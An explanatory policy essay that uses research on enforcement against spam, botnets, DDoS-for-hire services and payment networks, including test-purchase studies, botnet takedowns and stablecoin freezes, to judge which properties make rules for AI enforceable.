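# What enforcement against spam, malware and botnets shows about which AI rules can be enforced

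## How spam and botnets work, and who can act against them

Spam is unsolicited bulk email, usually sent to sell something or to cheat the reader. Malware is software that works against the owner of the device it runs on. A botnet is a set of malware-infected devices that one operator controls remotely without their owners' knowledge, and sending spam is one of its oldest uses. Governments and companies have fought all three for more than twenty years with criminal charges, lawsuits, server seizures and contract terms, and researchers have measured many of these efforts. Lawmakers now writing rules for artificial intelligence can use this record to learn what reduced the harm and for how long, and to judge which AI rules resemble the ones that worked.

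Spam and botnets are still widespread. Kaspersky (2026), a security company, classed 44.99 percent of the world's email traffic in 2025 as spam, counting scams and messages that carry malware. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026), from an organisation that tracks such abuse, lists 14,952 command servers, the computers that send instructions to infected devices, for the first half of 2026. That was 30 percent fewer than in the previous half-year and roughly the same as in early 2024.

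Besides sending spam, botnets carry out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many devices flood a target with traffic until it can no longer serve its real users. Operators also rent out the devices they control. Some do this openly. *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (Krebs, 2026) describes a service, owned by a publicly traded Israeli company, that security firms had linked to a botnet of at least two million devices, many of them smart TVs and streaming boxes. Customers paid to send traffic through these devices, mostly for purposes such as advertising fraud and breaking into accounts.

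### One message, from infected computer to parcel

The best account of how spam makes money is *Click Trajectories* (2011), by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010, some of it from bots they ran in a controlled environment. They then visited the advertised sites and placed more than 100 orders. One of those orders can be traced from start to finish.

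On 27 October an infected computer in the Grum botnet sent an email titled "VIAGRA Official Site" with a picture of tablets and their prices. The internet provider that connected the computer could have cut it off or warned its owner, and the recipient's email provider could have filtered the message out. Most commercial anti-spam products work at this delivery stage, but enough spam gets past them for the business to continue.

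Clicking the picture led to medicshopnerx.ru. Someone had registered that name nine days earlier through reg.ru, a Russian domain registrar, a company that sells domain names and has them entered in the internet's address system. A registrar can suspend a name, but this one still worked when the researchers wrote their paper. A machine in China translated the name into the numerical address of a machine in Brazil, which delivered the web page. The hosting companies, which rent out such machines or space on them, could have switched either one off. If a hosting company didn't act, the larger networks that connect it to the rest of the internet could have refused to carry its traffic.

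The page showed a shop called Pharmacy Express, one brand of Mailien, an affiliate program based in Russia. An affiliate program supplies the shop design, the shopping cart, the payment arrangements and the shipping, while the spammer only brings in customers, typically for a commission of 30 to 50 percent. So the spammer and the people who run the shop are usually in different businesses, and an arrest on one side leaves the other free to find new partners. No ordinary company is in a position to close an affiliate program itself. Police can if they have jurisdiction over the people who run it, and they have occasionally done so.

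At checkout, the shop sent the buyer to a payment page on a server in Turkey. The buyer's bank then sent the money through the card network to Azerigazbank in Baku, where the seller had a merchant account, which lets a business accept cards. Several companies could have intervened at this point. Azerigazbank could have closed the account, and the card network could have fined or expelled Azerigazbank. The buyer's bank could have declined the charge, and so could a payment processor, a company that many merchants use to handle card payments.

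Ten days later the tablets arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India. The supplier could also have refused the business, but Levchenko and colleagues found no bottleneck among suppliers and guessed that there were many.

A single sale thus ran through Russia, China, Brazil, Turkey, Azerbaijan and India, and no one court could give orders in all of them. Nearly every step depended on an intermediary, a company whose ordinary service the abuser was using. Enforcers could therefore intervene at many points, but some interventions would cost the seller far more than others. Levchenko and colleagues divided that cost into the price of replacing the lost resource and the sales lost in the meantime. They could not put exact figures on either, but the differences in scale were clear. A domain name cost under a dollar in bulk. A thousand compromised computers cost about $200 in Western countries and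 $5 to $10 in Asia. A merchant account took days or weeks to set up, the researchers found nobody who would provide one in less than five days, and few banks would take such customers. A chokepoint is a resource like this, which has few suppliers and is slow or expensive to replace.

### Central and peer-to-peer botnets

The sale also involved the Grum botnet, and stopping its infected machines is a separate problem. In the simplest botnet design, every infected device contacts a command server for instructions. This design is easy to build but also easy to disrupt. If the hosting company switches off the server, or the registrar suspends the domain name the devices use to find it, the operator loses control of all of them at once. Defenders can also redirect the domain name to a server of their own, called a sinkhole. The infected devices then contact the sinkhole, which lets the defenders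 count them and have their owners warned.

*SoK*, a 2013 study by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, describes two ways operators adapted. They used command domains whose numerical address keeps changing among a large pool of hijacked machines, and malware that computes new domain names from the current date, so that infected devices know where to look next. Other operators got rid of the server altogether by building peer-to-peer botnets, in which each device keeps a list of some other infected devices, its peer list, and contacts them regularly. The operator sends a new order to a few machines, and it spreads from neighbour to neighbour. Losing any single machine would not end the botnet, and no hosting company or registrar controls the channel.

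Rossow and colleagues model a peer-to-peer botnet as a directed graph, with an edge from one device to another whenever the first has the second on its peer list. Switching off one device removes a few edges and changes little. In a sinkholing attack, defenders instead replace the peer-list entries that lead to other infected devices with entries that lead to the sinkhole, until the lists contain nothing else. This is possible because the devices must cooperate for the botnet to function but have no secure way to check each other's identity. Such a check would require a central authority, which the design avoids.

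The Sality botnet first appeared in 2003 and went peer-to-peer in 2008. Rossow and colleagues rated it among the harder targets because each device scored its peers by reputation. On 31 August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike, working with the FBI and several European police forces, nevertheless cut the operator off from more than 15,000 machines. According to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026), every device checked its list of peers every 40 minutes and eventually dropped those that no longer answered. The company interfered with this check so that devices dropped genuine peers, and put sinkholes in their place. Most of the machines were behind firewalls that blocked direct contact, so the defenders had to wait for each one to contact a sinkhole. The operator could not send out a repair, and a new version of Sality would have had to compete with the old one for the program files it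 attaches itself to in order to spread.

The machines are cut off, but malware that Sality had already installed keeps running on them. For the past eight years, that has mainly meant a program that replaces any cryptocurrency address a victim copies with one belonging to the operator. Removing it is slow. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers to find the infected devices.

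Enforcement can probably work against a botnet without a centre, despite Sality's 23 years. Rossow and colleagues found that ZeroAccess, another of the longest-lived peer-to-peer botnets of its day, was fairly easy to sinkhole in principle, so a long life may only mean that nobody had made the effort. The effort is considerable, though, and Europol dates the police work on Sality back to 2017. Taking down a peer-to-peer botnet requires specialists who understand its protocol well enough to join it, whereas one cooperative hosting company can be enough to take down a central one.

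### Four routes of enforcement

Criminal prosecution is the most visible way to act against spam and botnets. Prosecutors charge the people responsible, in the United States mainly under anti-spam and computer misuse laws, and obtain warrants to seize servers and domain names. Prosecution depends on finding the person and on a country being willing to arrest them. In February, Krebs on Security (2026) named a man after what the site describes as a campaign of DDoS attacks and harassment against its author. He now faces hacking charges in Canada and the United States.

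Civil suits have lower requirements than criminal cases. A company harmed by the abuse can sue and ask a judge to order a registrar or host to hand over a domain name, even if nobody knows who the operator is. Regulators, such as consumer protection or telecommunications agencies, can fine a sender or an intermediary, usually on a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires.

Companies also impose private rules by contract. Card networks, for example, threaten their member banks with fines and exclusion. Test purchases by Levchenko and colleagues suggest that such rules can work. Every payment carries a code for the type of goods, and although the sellers were offering unlicensed drugs and pirated software, 85 percent of the pharmacy orders and all of the software orders were coded correctly. The researchers suspected that this was because Visa heavily fined banks with miscoded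 accounts. They judged that whatever pressure the networks put on the sales themselves was too weak to stop them.

In practice, enforcers combine these routes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes an operation on 19 March 2026 against four botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together they contained more than three million devices, mostly ones such as video recorders, web cameras and routers. American investigators served warrants to seize domains and servers, police in Canada and Germany targeted the suspected operators, and about twenty companies and other organisations helped, including Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and PayPal.

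### Activity and effect

Announcements of such operations mostly list what the authorities did, such as seizing servers and arresting people. *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026) reported that American officials acting against the Gootloader malware in November 2026 had removed it from more than 100 servers and seized domain names. The effect of an operation is the difference between the abuse that followed and the abuse there would have been without it. The second amount can only be estimated, and a count of seizures doesn't help estimate it.

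Without an estimate of what would have happened anyway, the quarterly attack totals after the March operation cannot settle how much the police contributed. Cloudflare (2026), which filters attack traffic for a large part of the web, blocked 130 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the first quarter of the year and 805 in the second, directly after the seizures. In the third quarter the number fell to 251, and Cloudflare's next report (2026) suggests that the action against the four botnets may be the reason, but that leaves the spring increase unexplained. The total number of network-level attacks in the third quarter was 18.2 million, 208 percent more than a year earlier. Nearly all were small by Cloudflare's standards, but 100 megabits per second, a ten-thousandth of a terabit, is enough to overwhelm a website. Fewer giant attacks and many more small ones could therefore count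 as success or failure, depending on whose website is attacked.

Displacement, the criminologists' term for crime that moves in response to prevention, is one reason a real local drop can mislead. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025), a study of police crackdowns in the Brazilian city of Fortaleza, uses a standard definition in which crime can shift to another place, time, target, offence, tactic or offender. Anyone who measures crime only where the police acted will overstate the benefit if some of it moved. Sometimes, though, crime also falls in neighbouring areas that the police never targeted.

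Botnets show several of these shifts. After a security firm disclosed in January 2026 how the Kimwolf botnet was spreading, its growth slowed somewhat, but Krebs on Security (2026) reports that other botnets then copied the method and competed for the same vulnerable devices. The registrars that operators use also change. By Spamhaus' count, Reg.ru, the registrar behind the Pharmacy Express address, had 3,883 domain names linked to command servers in the second half of 2025 and only 369 in the following six months. Over the same period, the figure for PDR, a registrar in India, rose from 320 to 3,204. Operators may have switched from one registrar to the other, but the totals don't show whether the same people were buying. Spamhaus also attributes the earlier peak in Russian domain names to a single malware campaign, which may have ended.

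Rebound is the return of abuse towards its earlier level after an intervention. Arnold (2026), in *Botnet Spotlight*, describes Latrodectus, malware that resurfaced in the second half of 2025 after law enforcement had acted against it. By the middle of 2026 it had again dropped out of Spamhaus' twenty most common malware families, so the rebound did not last. Whether an intervention appears to have worked can depend on how long abuse is measured afterwards. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, found that a worldwide seizure of DDoS-for-hire websites reduced attacks for about six weeks at most, and a study that stopped counting after a month would have missed the recovery.

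## What economic theory predicts about enforceable rules

Enforcement can make offenders afraid of punishment, make their business more expensive to run, or give other companies a reason to refuse them service. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when each should succeed. Those conditions often don't hold online, which helps explain why so many effects of enforcement are short-lived.

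### Deterrence

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats crime as an ordinary economic choice. People offend if they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. Let Y be the gain from an offence, p the probability of conviction, and f the punishment, expressed as the sum of money that would hurt the offender equally. The expected utility of the offence is then

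pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where U measures how much a given sum matters to that person. For someone indifferent to risk, this comes down to Y − pf. Leaving aside what the offender could earn honestly, the threat deters when pf is larger than Y.

Suppose a botnet operator stands to gain $100,000 and faces a prison sentence as bad as losing $2 million. The threat deters the operator if the probability of conviction is above 5 percent, because 5 percent of $2 million is $100,000. At 0.5 percent, the expected penalty is only $10,000, far less than the gain. Deterrence would then require a penalty as bad as losing more than $20 million.

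Governments are tempted to raise penalties because it looks cheap. A longer sentence doesn't require more police, judges and juries, as a higher probability of conviction does. Becker suggests this is why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few offenders but punished them severely.

This approach soon reaches the limit of available penalties for malware. The law professors Lichtman and Posner (2004) note in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* that some estimates put the damage from a single worm in the billions of dollars, far more than its author could pay. Prison terms have limits too, and juries hesitate to impose very long ones for non-violent crimes. An offender who already faces the maximum penalty has no reason to limit the damage.

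The formula's main weakness is that real offenders don't seem to respond equally to p and f. Becker knew of estimates for seven felonies in which the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect, and concluded that offenders must like risk. A 5 percent chance of losing $2 million and a 50 percent chance of losing $200,000 have the same expected loss, but someone who likes risk prefers the first. Later reviews also found that certainty matters more than severity. Durlauf and Nagin, for example, found little evidence that harsher sentences deter strongly and very substantial evidence that certainty of punishment does. One explanation in Nagin's *Deterrence* is that getting caught brings other people's disapproval, whatever the sentence. Most of this research concerns ordinary crime within reach of local police, so it may not apply exactly to a botnet operator abroad, but it still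 suggests that a severe penalty is a poor substitute for a real chance of being caught.

Becker looked for the level of enforcement that minimizes the total loss to society, counting the net harm from offences, the expense of catching and convicting people, and the cost of punishing them. That level normally leaves some offenders unpunished, so a rule can be worth enforcing even if people go on breaking it.

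Convictions may also fail to reduce the abuse if other people take over the business. *Concentrating Correctly on Cybercrime Concentration* (Clayton, Moore and Christin, 2015) points out that arresting all five people behind a scam doesn't prevent another five, or fifty, from copying it. After the authorities shut down Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace, several imitators took its place and the trade as a whole became more robust.

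### Replacement cost

An enforcer can damage a business without finding its owner. The two costs that Levchenko and colleagues distinguished, replacement and lost sales, add up to the damage:

damage = R + v × t,

where R is the price of the replacement, v the daily revenue and t the number of days without it. The defender then compares this sum with the cost of intervening.

Suppose an illegal online pharmacy makes $2,400 a day. When a registrar suspends its domain name, the pharmacy pays $10 for a new one and loses an hour of sales, worth $100, so the damage is $110. When a bank closes its merchant account, the pharmacy pays $5,000 in fees and loses ten days of sales while it waits for another account, so the damage is $29,000. If either intervention costs the defender $500, suspending the domain name does 22 cents of damage per dollar spent, and closing the account does $58.

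Even a $29,000 loss wouldn't necessarily close the pharmacy. Once it has a new account, it earns back the $5,000 in fees in just over two days. Reopening is unprofitable if an enforcer closes every new account within two days, but an enforcer who returns a month later only reduces the profit. If the pharmacy keeps a spare account, it loses no sales, and its loss falls to the $5,000 needed for another spare.

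So the outcome depends partly on whether enforcers can act faster than sellers can adapt. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card-issuing banks refuse certain payments to any bank that undercover purchases had linked to spam. They thought this blacklist could be updated much faster than sellers could find new banks, though they expected political resistance.

Having fewer suppliers means less work for the defender, who can call one dominant supplier instead of a hundred small ones. But a dominant supplier isn't necessarily a chokepoint. In the data of Levchenko and colleagues, a single Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40 percent of the domains that spam advertised, but a customer it turned away could go to one of roughly 900 other registrars accredited at the time.

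The main weakness of the replacement-cost argument in practice is that researchers can observe which suppliers abusers use today but have to guess where they would go next. Clayton and colleagues reviewed a decade of cybercrime studies and found that researchers often noticed a concentration and then recommended attacking it. Clayton and colleagues propose first checking whether the concentration is real. PhishTank, a public list of fraudulent websites, contained about 40 percent of all phishing addresses but all of those targeting PayPal, so studies using the list exaggerated PayPal's share. Samples can also hide a concentration. Levchenko and colleagues saw no bottleneck among drug suppliers, but a later study that Clayton and colleagues cite traced the stock of about half the unlicensed pharmacies it surveyed to at most nine production facilities.

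Criminals' reliance on a few suppliers is a real concentration only if it has a structural reason. Making convincing counterfeit pills, for example, takes expensive, tightly controlled equipment that criminals can't easily replace if they lose access to it. If criminals share a registrar only because it is cheap, pressure on it raises their costs slightly and scatters them among its competitors, where they may be harder to track. Clayton and colleagues therefore recommend that the enforcer predict how criminals will respond, then ask whether anyone with the power to intervene wants to. A police officer whose promotion depends on the number of cases solved may prefer closing many small websites to pursuing one payment processor.

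### The cheapest preventer

Legal economists have a standard answer to who should have to act. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) would place the cost of an accident on the party best able to compare that cost with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. This party is called the cheapest cost avoider. Suppose an infected home computer will do $200 of damage to strangers. Its owner would need $150 worth of time to find and remove the malware, while the internet provider could spot the odd traffic and deal with it for $20. Making the provider responsible would prevent the damage at the lowest cost.

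The provider didn't write the malware. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should hold a party liable for misconduct it didn't commit but could have prevented, such as an accountant whose client commits fraud. Lichtman and Posner begin with cases where no such rule is needed. If a delivery driver is easy to identify, can pay for any accident and can bargain with the employer, the two will divide responsibility sensibly in their contract, regardless of the legal rule. Holding the employer liable becomes useful when the driver can't pay or can't be found, or when bargaining is too difficult.

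Malware authors are hard to find and can't pay damages, and Lichtman and Posner doubt that the many internet providers could keep a network of security contracts up to date. Providers could, however, reduce the harm by comparing a customer's traffic with its usual pattern, as banks do to detect stolen cards, and by cutting off computers with badly outdated protection. Lichtman and Posner concede that being able to reduce harm doesn't by itself justify liability. A telephone company could deter crank calls by monitoring everyone's calling patterns, but the loss of privacy and the interference with legitimate calls would outweigh the benefit.

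The best-known objection is that liable companies will turn away lawful customers. Suppose a provider earns $2 a month from a customer who has a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of causing a $5,000 claim against it. The expected claim is $5 a month, so the provider drops the customer, even if the connection is worth $50 a month to that customer. *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* (Hamdani, 2002) describes a real example. In April 2000 the band Metallica sued Yale University because students were using the music-sharing service Napster on its network, and Yale immediately blocked Napster. The block hurt the students more than it hurt Yale, which bore the legal risk.

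Lichtman and Posner reply that a provider can raise its price. In the example, an extra $3 a month would cover the risk, and the customer would gladly pay it. They accept that some people would still go offline, and that merchants and friends would lose the benefit of their presence. But they would subsidise access instead of excusing providers from taking care, and they note that restaurants still face health inspections despite bringing business to the neighbourhood.

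Their reply works better for a customer's whole subscription than for a single blocked file or message, where bargaining would cost more than the item is worth. Hamdani's remedies fit single items better. An auction site takes a share of every sale and loses money when it removes a lawful listing, so strict liability with reduced penalties might give it roughly the right incentive. A university that provides free access loses no such income when it blocks lawful use. For providers like that, Hamdani would have lawmakers or courts decide how much monitoring is enough. Either way, over-blocking should be worst where a company earns little from the customers it refuses and can't easily tell lawful use from unlawful use.

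Liability can also discourage companies from looking for abuse at all. Lichtman and Posner describe two American defamation cases from the 1990s. One court excused CompuServe, an early online service, because it passed material on without reviewing it. Another court treated Prodigy, a competitor, as a publisher because Prodigy deleted some posts. Filtering had become a legal risk, and in 1996 Congress responded with broad immunity. For malware, Lichtman and Posner suggest making the provider prove that it took adequate precautions, so that it can't defend itself by saying it didn't know about the abuse.

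Foreign providers are a harder problem. If 199 countries regulate their providers well and one does not, criminals everywhere can route their traffic through that country. Lichtman and Posner answer that domestic providers can still watch for suspicious incoming traffic, and that a group of large economies could refuse traffic from countries without adequate rules. The second proposal would require extraordinary cooperation.

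It is also unclear how much a legal duty adds to what companies already do. A working paper announced on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2012) argues that Lichtman and Posner overlooked the informal rules and punishments that internet providers had developed against malware and botnets. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), writing about corporate wrongdoing, sets a standard that is difficult to meet in any industry: liability for gatekeepers is justified only if adding it to the existing rules deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives.

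### Six properties to test

Together these arguments suggest six properties that should make a rule easier to enforce. The first two are cheap detection and legal or contractual reach, because Becker's p depends on noticing a violation and then reaching someone who can be made to answer for it. The replacement formula adds concentration, which lowers the defender's cost, and costly replacement, which raises the abuser's. The fifth is repeated enforcement, which is needed because the pharmacy reopens after ten days. The sixth is the intermediary's incentive, which comes from the liability argument. *The Economics of Online Crime*, by Moore, Clayton and Anderson, traces their field to the observation that misaligned incentives explain security failures at least as often as technical faults do.

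| Property | Question for the evidence | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | How many suppliers offer the resource? | Abusers can choose among hundreds |
| Costly replacement | How long does replacement take, and what does it cost? | The business is running again within hours |
| Legal or contractual reach | Can a court or a contract bind the supplier? | The supplier can safely ignore every order |
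| Cheap detection | Can an outsider detect a violation cheaply? | Only the abuser knows that it happened |
| Incentive for the intermediary | What does the company lose by ignoring the abuse? | It keeps the fees and risks nothing |
| Repeated enforcement | Can the enforcer act again as soon as the abuse returns? | Each action takes years to prepare |

These are working hypotheses, and the properties they describe probably can't simply be added together. A bank that handles every payment is no use to an enforcer if no court or card network can put pressure on it. Strength in one property might sometimes make up for weakness in another, as when an enforcer acts so often that even cheap replacements become a burden. Enforcement can also change the properties themselves, since operators who lose a supplier may spread their business over several new ones.

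The record could contradict the list in several ways. If seizing something cheap and easy to replace kept abuse down for years, replacement cost would matter less than Levchenko and colleagues supposed. If harsh sentences reduced abuse where the chance of arrest stayed tiny, severity would deserve more weight. If a rule had all six properties and still had no effect on the amount of abuse, that would suggest the list omits something important.

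## Test purchases that traced the payments behind spam

In theory a seller's bank is a better target than its registrar, but an enforcer first has to find out which bank the seller uses. The shop's website doesn't name it, so researchers placed orders to find out. Levchenko and colleagues arranged for a card issuer to give them a new prepaid Visa card for every order and its record of each transaction. That record includes a number identifying the seller's bank. They attempted 120 orders. A bank authorised the charge for 76, and those went through only 13 banks.

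A few purchases could represent nearly a billion web addresses because much of the spam led to a small number of businesses. The researchers grouped the shops' pages by similarities in their code and found 45 affiliate programs and store brands selling medicines, replica luxury goods or pirated software. Shops in the same program almost always used the same bank, so a few orders were enough to match all of a program's domain names to a bank. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for the shops advertised in over 95 percent of the spam for these goods. This figure measures advertising, not sales, and leaves out pornography and gambling, which the researchers did not study.

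### Why a large share did not make a chokepoint

The same data made registrars and hosting companies look like good targets. NauNet had registered a large share of the domains, one Romanian company, Evolva Telecom, hosted more than 10 percent of the web servers, and over 80 percent of the spam led to sites at just 100 IP addresses.

But a seller could replace a lost server almost as easily as a lost domain name. Hosting from companies that ignored complaints started at about $30 a month, and sellers could choose from thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked computers. Spammers already treated many domain names as disposable. About a third of the addresses the researchers visited redirected the browser to another site, so blocking the domain name in the email could leave the shop online.

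Merchant accounts, by contrast, were slow to replace. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the main study. Many sellers changed banks during that time, but the researchers found only one bank they hadn't already seen. This suggests that few banks were willing to serve these sellers, although sellers under little pressure had no strong reason to look further.

More banks handled these payments than had first appeared. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 25 pharmacy programs and 15 software programs for about two years. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, and counted 30 banks. The Latvian bank dropped nearly all of these sellers in February 2011, and sellers used the main Azerbaijani bank far less after the first study had named it. Business moved to other banks in Azerbaijan and Latvia, and to Mauritius, Georgia and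 China. Several of the largest pharmacy programs changed banks at the same time, which suggests that they shared a payment company. The business may therefore have been concentrated among such payment companies, which a list of banks doesn't show.

### From a test purchase to a closed account

While the researchers were placing their test orders, Visa and the owners of counterfeited brands began to act. In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high risk, raised its fines and listed the sale of counterfeit goods as an example of an illegal transaction. It also began requiring banks that took on new high-risk internet merchants to have $100 million in equity. At about the same time, brand owners and payment companies agreed with the White House on a faster way to handle complaints.

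A brand owner, such as a software company, first orders a counterfeit copy of its own product. It sends the evidence to Visa, which traces the payment to the seller's bank and asks the bank to act. A bank that refuses faces fines that rise with each violation and could eventually lose the right to issue merchant accounts, so closing the seller's account is cheaper. In all but a few cases, McCoy and colleagues stopped seeing an account in their test purchases within 30 days of the complaint.

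The brand owner spends perhaps a few tens of dollars on a test purchase, and the seller can lose far more than a few days' sales. Banks that accept high-risk merchants commonly hold back 10 percent of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines, and a seller accused of a crime can forfeit all the money held back. The illegal pharmacy in the earlier example, with sales of $2,400 a day, would have $43,200 held back after 180 days. That is more than the $29,000 it loses in fees and missed sales, and keeping a spare account would not recover it. In many of the cases McCoy and colleagues studied, the forfeited sum could exceed $1 million.

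### What sellers did next

Sellers also lose or abandon accounts for other reasons, such as a high rate of refunds or a nervous bank. McCoy and colleagues therefore compared 48 accounts that went out of use after a complaint with 185 that went out of use without one, checking what happened when someone next tried to buy from the same program.

| Accounts that went out of use | Next purchase at the same bank | Next purchase at a different bank | No later purchase succeeded |
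|---|---|---|---|
| Software, complaint (16) | 2 (13%) | 8 (50%) | 6 (38%) |
| Software, no complaint (44) | 18 (41%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (18%) |
| Pharmacy, complaint (32) | 3 (9%) | 25 (78%) | 4 (13%) |
| Pharmacy, no complaint (141) | 49 (35%) | 66 (47%) | 26 (18%) |
| All, complaint (48) | 5 (10%) | 33 (69%) | 10 (21%) |
| All, no complaint (185) | 67 (36%) | 84 (45%) | 34 (18%) |

After a complaint, the next purchase went through a different bank 69 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent when there was no complaint. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large, and it makes sense that a bank threatened with fines would not open another account for the same customer. The evidence that complaints put sellers out of business is much weaker. In 21 percent of cases with a complaint, no later purchase succeeded, only slightly more than the 18 percent without one.

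For software the gap was wider, 38 percent against 18, but the 38 percent represents only six of 16 accounts. If complaints had made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in nine. The true rate behind the 38 percent could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 61 percent. For pharmacies, with four accounts out of 32, it could be anywhere from 5 to 28 percent, so we can't tell from these figures whether complaints made pharmacies more or less likely to stop selling. These ranges are probably too narrow, because they treat accounts as independent, and programs that shared a payment company could lose their accounts together.

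The sellers' own messages are better evidence that the software trade was in trouble. In late November 2011 a program called OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A forum member wrote that the business was coming to an end, and a week later that all the software programs had closed, though at least two kept selling. Complaints weren't the only cause of the disruption. Latvijas Krajbanka, one of the four banks that had served the trade, was caught up in an unrelated banking crisis at about the same time.

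McCoy and colleagues attribute the success against software sellers to persistence. A major software manufacturer targeted all the programs and then each new account they opened, so any payment company that took them on could expect another complaint. The campaign against pharmacies was less thorough. PharmCash, a modest-sized program, lost its accounts at two banks, one in Mauritius and one in Georgia, after complaints in November 2011, and opened a new account at each bank. After a second round of complaints, it moved to two banks in China.

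This fits the replacement formula, but the pharmacy business was also larger, more sophisticated and more profitable, so comparing the two trades can't show how much persistence alone contributed. The study also didn't measure whether the amount of spam fell.

### Screening, false codes and dropped brands

Sellers tried to keep test buyers out. Fourteen pharmacy programs phoned customers to confirm an order before charging them, and others asked for a scan of a driving licence or a prescription. Some refused cards from particular issuers, so the researchers had to work with several issuers. The checks also drove away real customers. After one program demanded photo identification, an affiliate complained that only about 10 percent of orders were going through. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes how screening later became a business, with payment companies that served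 sellers of counterfeit goods and shared blacklists of test buyers.

Other sellers disguised what they sold. In 2010, close to 90 percent of pharmacy payments carried the correct code for the type of goods. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes as high risk, sellers began using codes for cosmetics or groceries, and by the last two months of the study close to 70 percent of pharmacy payments carried a false code. This would have weakened the blacklist that Levchenko and colleagues had proposed, because card issuers would have used these codes to decide which payments to refuse. But false codes also made the sellers' accounts easier to shut down, because many banks close a miscoded account as soon as they learn of it, whoever reports it.

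Only a brand's owner can complain that a shop is selling its products without permission, so two programs selling counterfeit software dropped the complaining company's products and went on selling counterfeits of other brands. Their banks kept processing payments despite several complaints. Some pharmacies likewise replaced Viagra and Cialis with generic equivalents, though fewer customers recognise those names.

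The case-by-case system at least let someone whose rights the seller had infringed decide whether to complain. In Scientific American's *Secret to Stopping Spam*, Stefan Savage, who co-wrote both spam studies, expected civil-liberties advocates to object to the wider use of payment networks to enforce public policy. The same concern applies to payment cut-offs for AI image services.

### PayPal against DDoS-for-hire services

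DDoS-for-hire services, or booters, are much smaller businesses than the pharmacy programs. One booter, Asylum Stresser, earned about $2,000 a month, 99 percent of it through PayPal, and could hardly have afforded the $25,000 to $50,000 that a high-risk merchant account cost. For *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015), Karami, Park and McCoy monitored booters' payment accounts for about six weeks in spring 2014, then began reporting them to PayPal. PayPal investigated, restricted the accounts so that the owners couldn't withdraw their money, and looked for more booters on its own.

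A new PayPal account was easy to get, so a single closure would have done little damage, but the researchers checked the sites every day and reported each replacement. Across the 23 booters analyzed, the average life of an account fell from 7.8 days to 3.1, and the share of time PayPal was unavailable rose from 20 to 63 percent. One booter went through 22 accounts after the reporting began, keeping each for less than two days on average. Frequent enforcement can apparently make up for how easily accounts are replaced, as long as the monitoring continues. Some booters made monitoring harder by hiding their web address from PayPal or asking customers to request payment details in a support ticket.

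Seven of the 23 booters closed, and most of the others turned to alternatives such as Bitcoin. The study had no comparison group, so it is unknown how many would have closed anyway. The researchers had also selected booters that could take PayPal at least half the time before the reporting began, so some decline was likely even without it. Still, one closed booter said on its home page that PayPal's restrictions had forced its operators to pay for servers out of their own pockets. Karami and colleagues did not measure whether the number of attacks fell.

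Bitcoin was a poor substitute for PayPal. Fewer than 2 percent of registered users paid at Lizard Stresser, a booter that accepted only Bitcoin, compared with 15 and 23 percent at two booters that took PayPal. Heavy press coverage had probably drawn curious people to Lizard Stresser who never meant to buy anything, but 42 of its 225 support requests came from people who wanted to pay by PayPal.

### Cryptocurrency as a way round payment controls

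Making payment inconvenient works much less well against ransomware, where attackers lock a victim's files or threaten to publish them. A booter's customer may give up if paying is difficult, but a company that needs its files back will find a way to buy bitcoin. No bank or issuer can freeze bitcoin itself, so enforcers have to target the exchanges where people trade it for ordinary money, or use sanctions that make it illegal to deal with certain addresses.

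Much other crime now uses stablecoins, tokens designed to hold the value of a currency, usually the dollar. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that they made up 84 percent of illicit transaction volume, according to The Defiant's *Crypto Crime Hits Record $154 Billion as Sanctioned States Turn to Blockchain*. Two stablecoins, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, account for over 80 percent of the market. Both companies can freeze their tokens at any address, and anyone can follow the transfers on a public ledger. Stablecoins therefore have at least three of the six properties: concentration, legal reach and fairly cheap detection.

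The issuers can also act fast. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) reports that they froze about $2.3 billion within hours of the October 2026 theft from the exchange Binance. Some of the frozen wallets did not belong to the hackers. Mistakes may be hard to undo, since Tether has unblocked only 3.6 percent of the addresses on its blacklist, according to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal.

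The frozen sums are small compared with the flow of criminal money. Tether froze $2.24 billion in twelve months, by EMM Legal's count, while TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) estimates illicit flows at $158 billion in 2025. That is about 1.4 percent, though the periods differ and the larger figure covers all cryptocurrencies. A freeze takes the money in a wallet, but a new wallet costs almost nothing, so the freeze doesn't interrupt the business for weeks the way losing a merchant account can.

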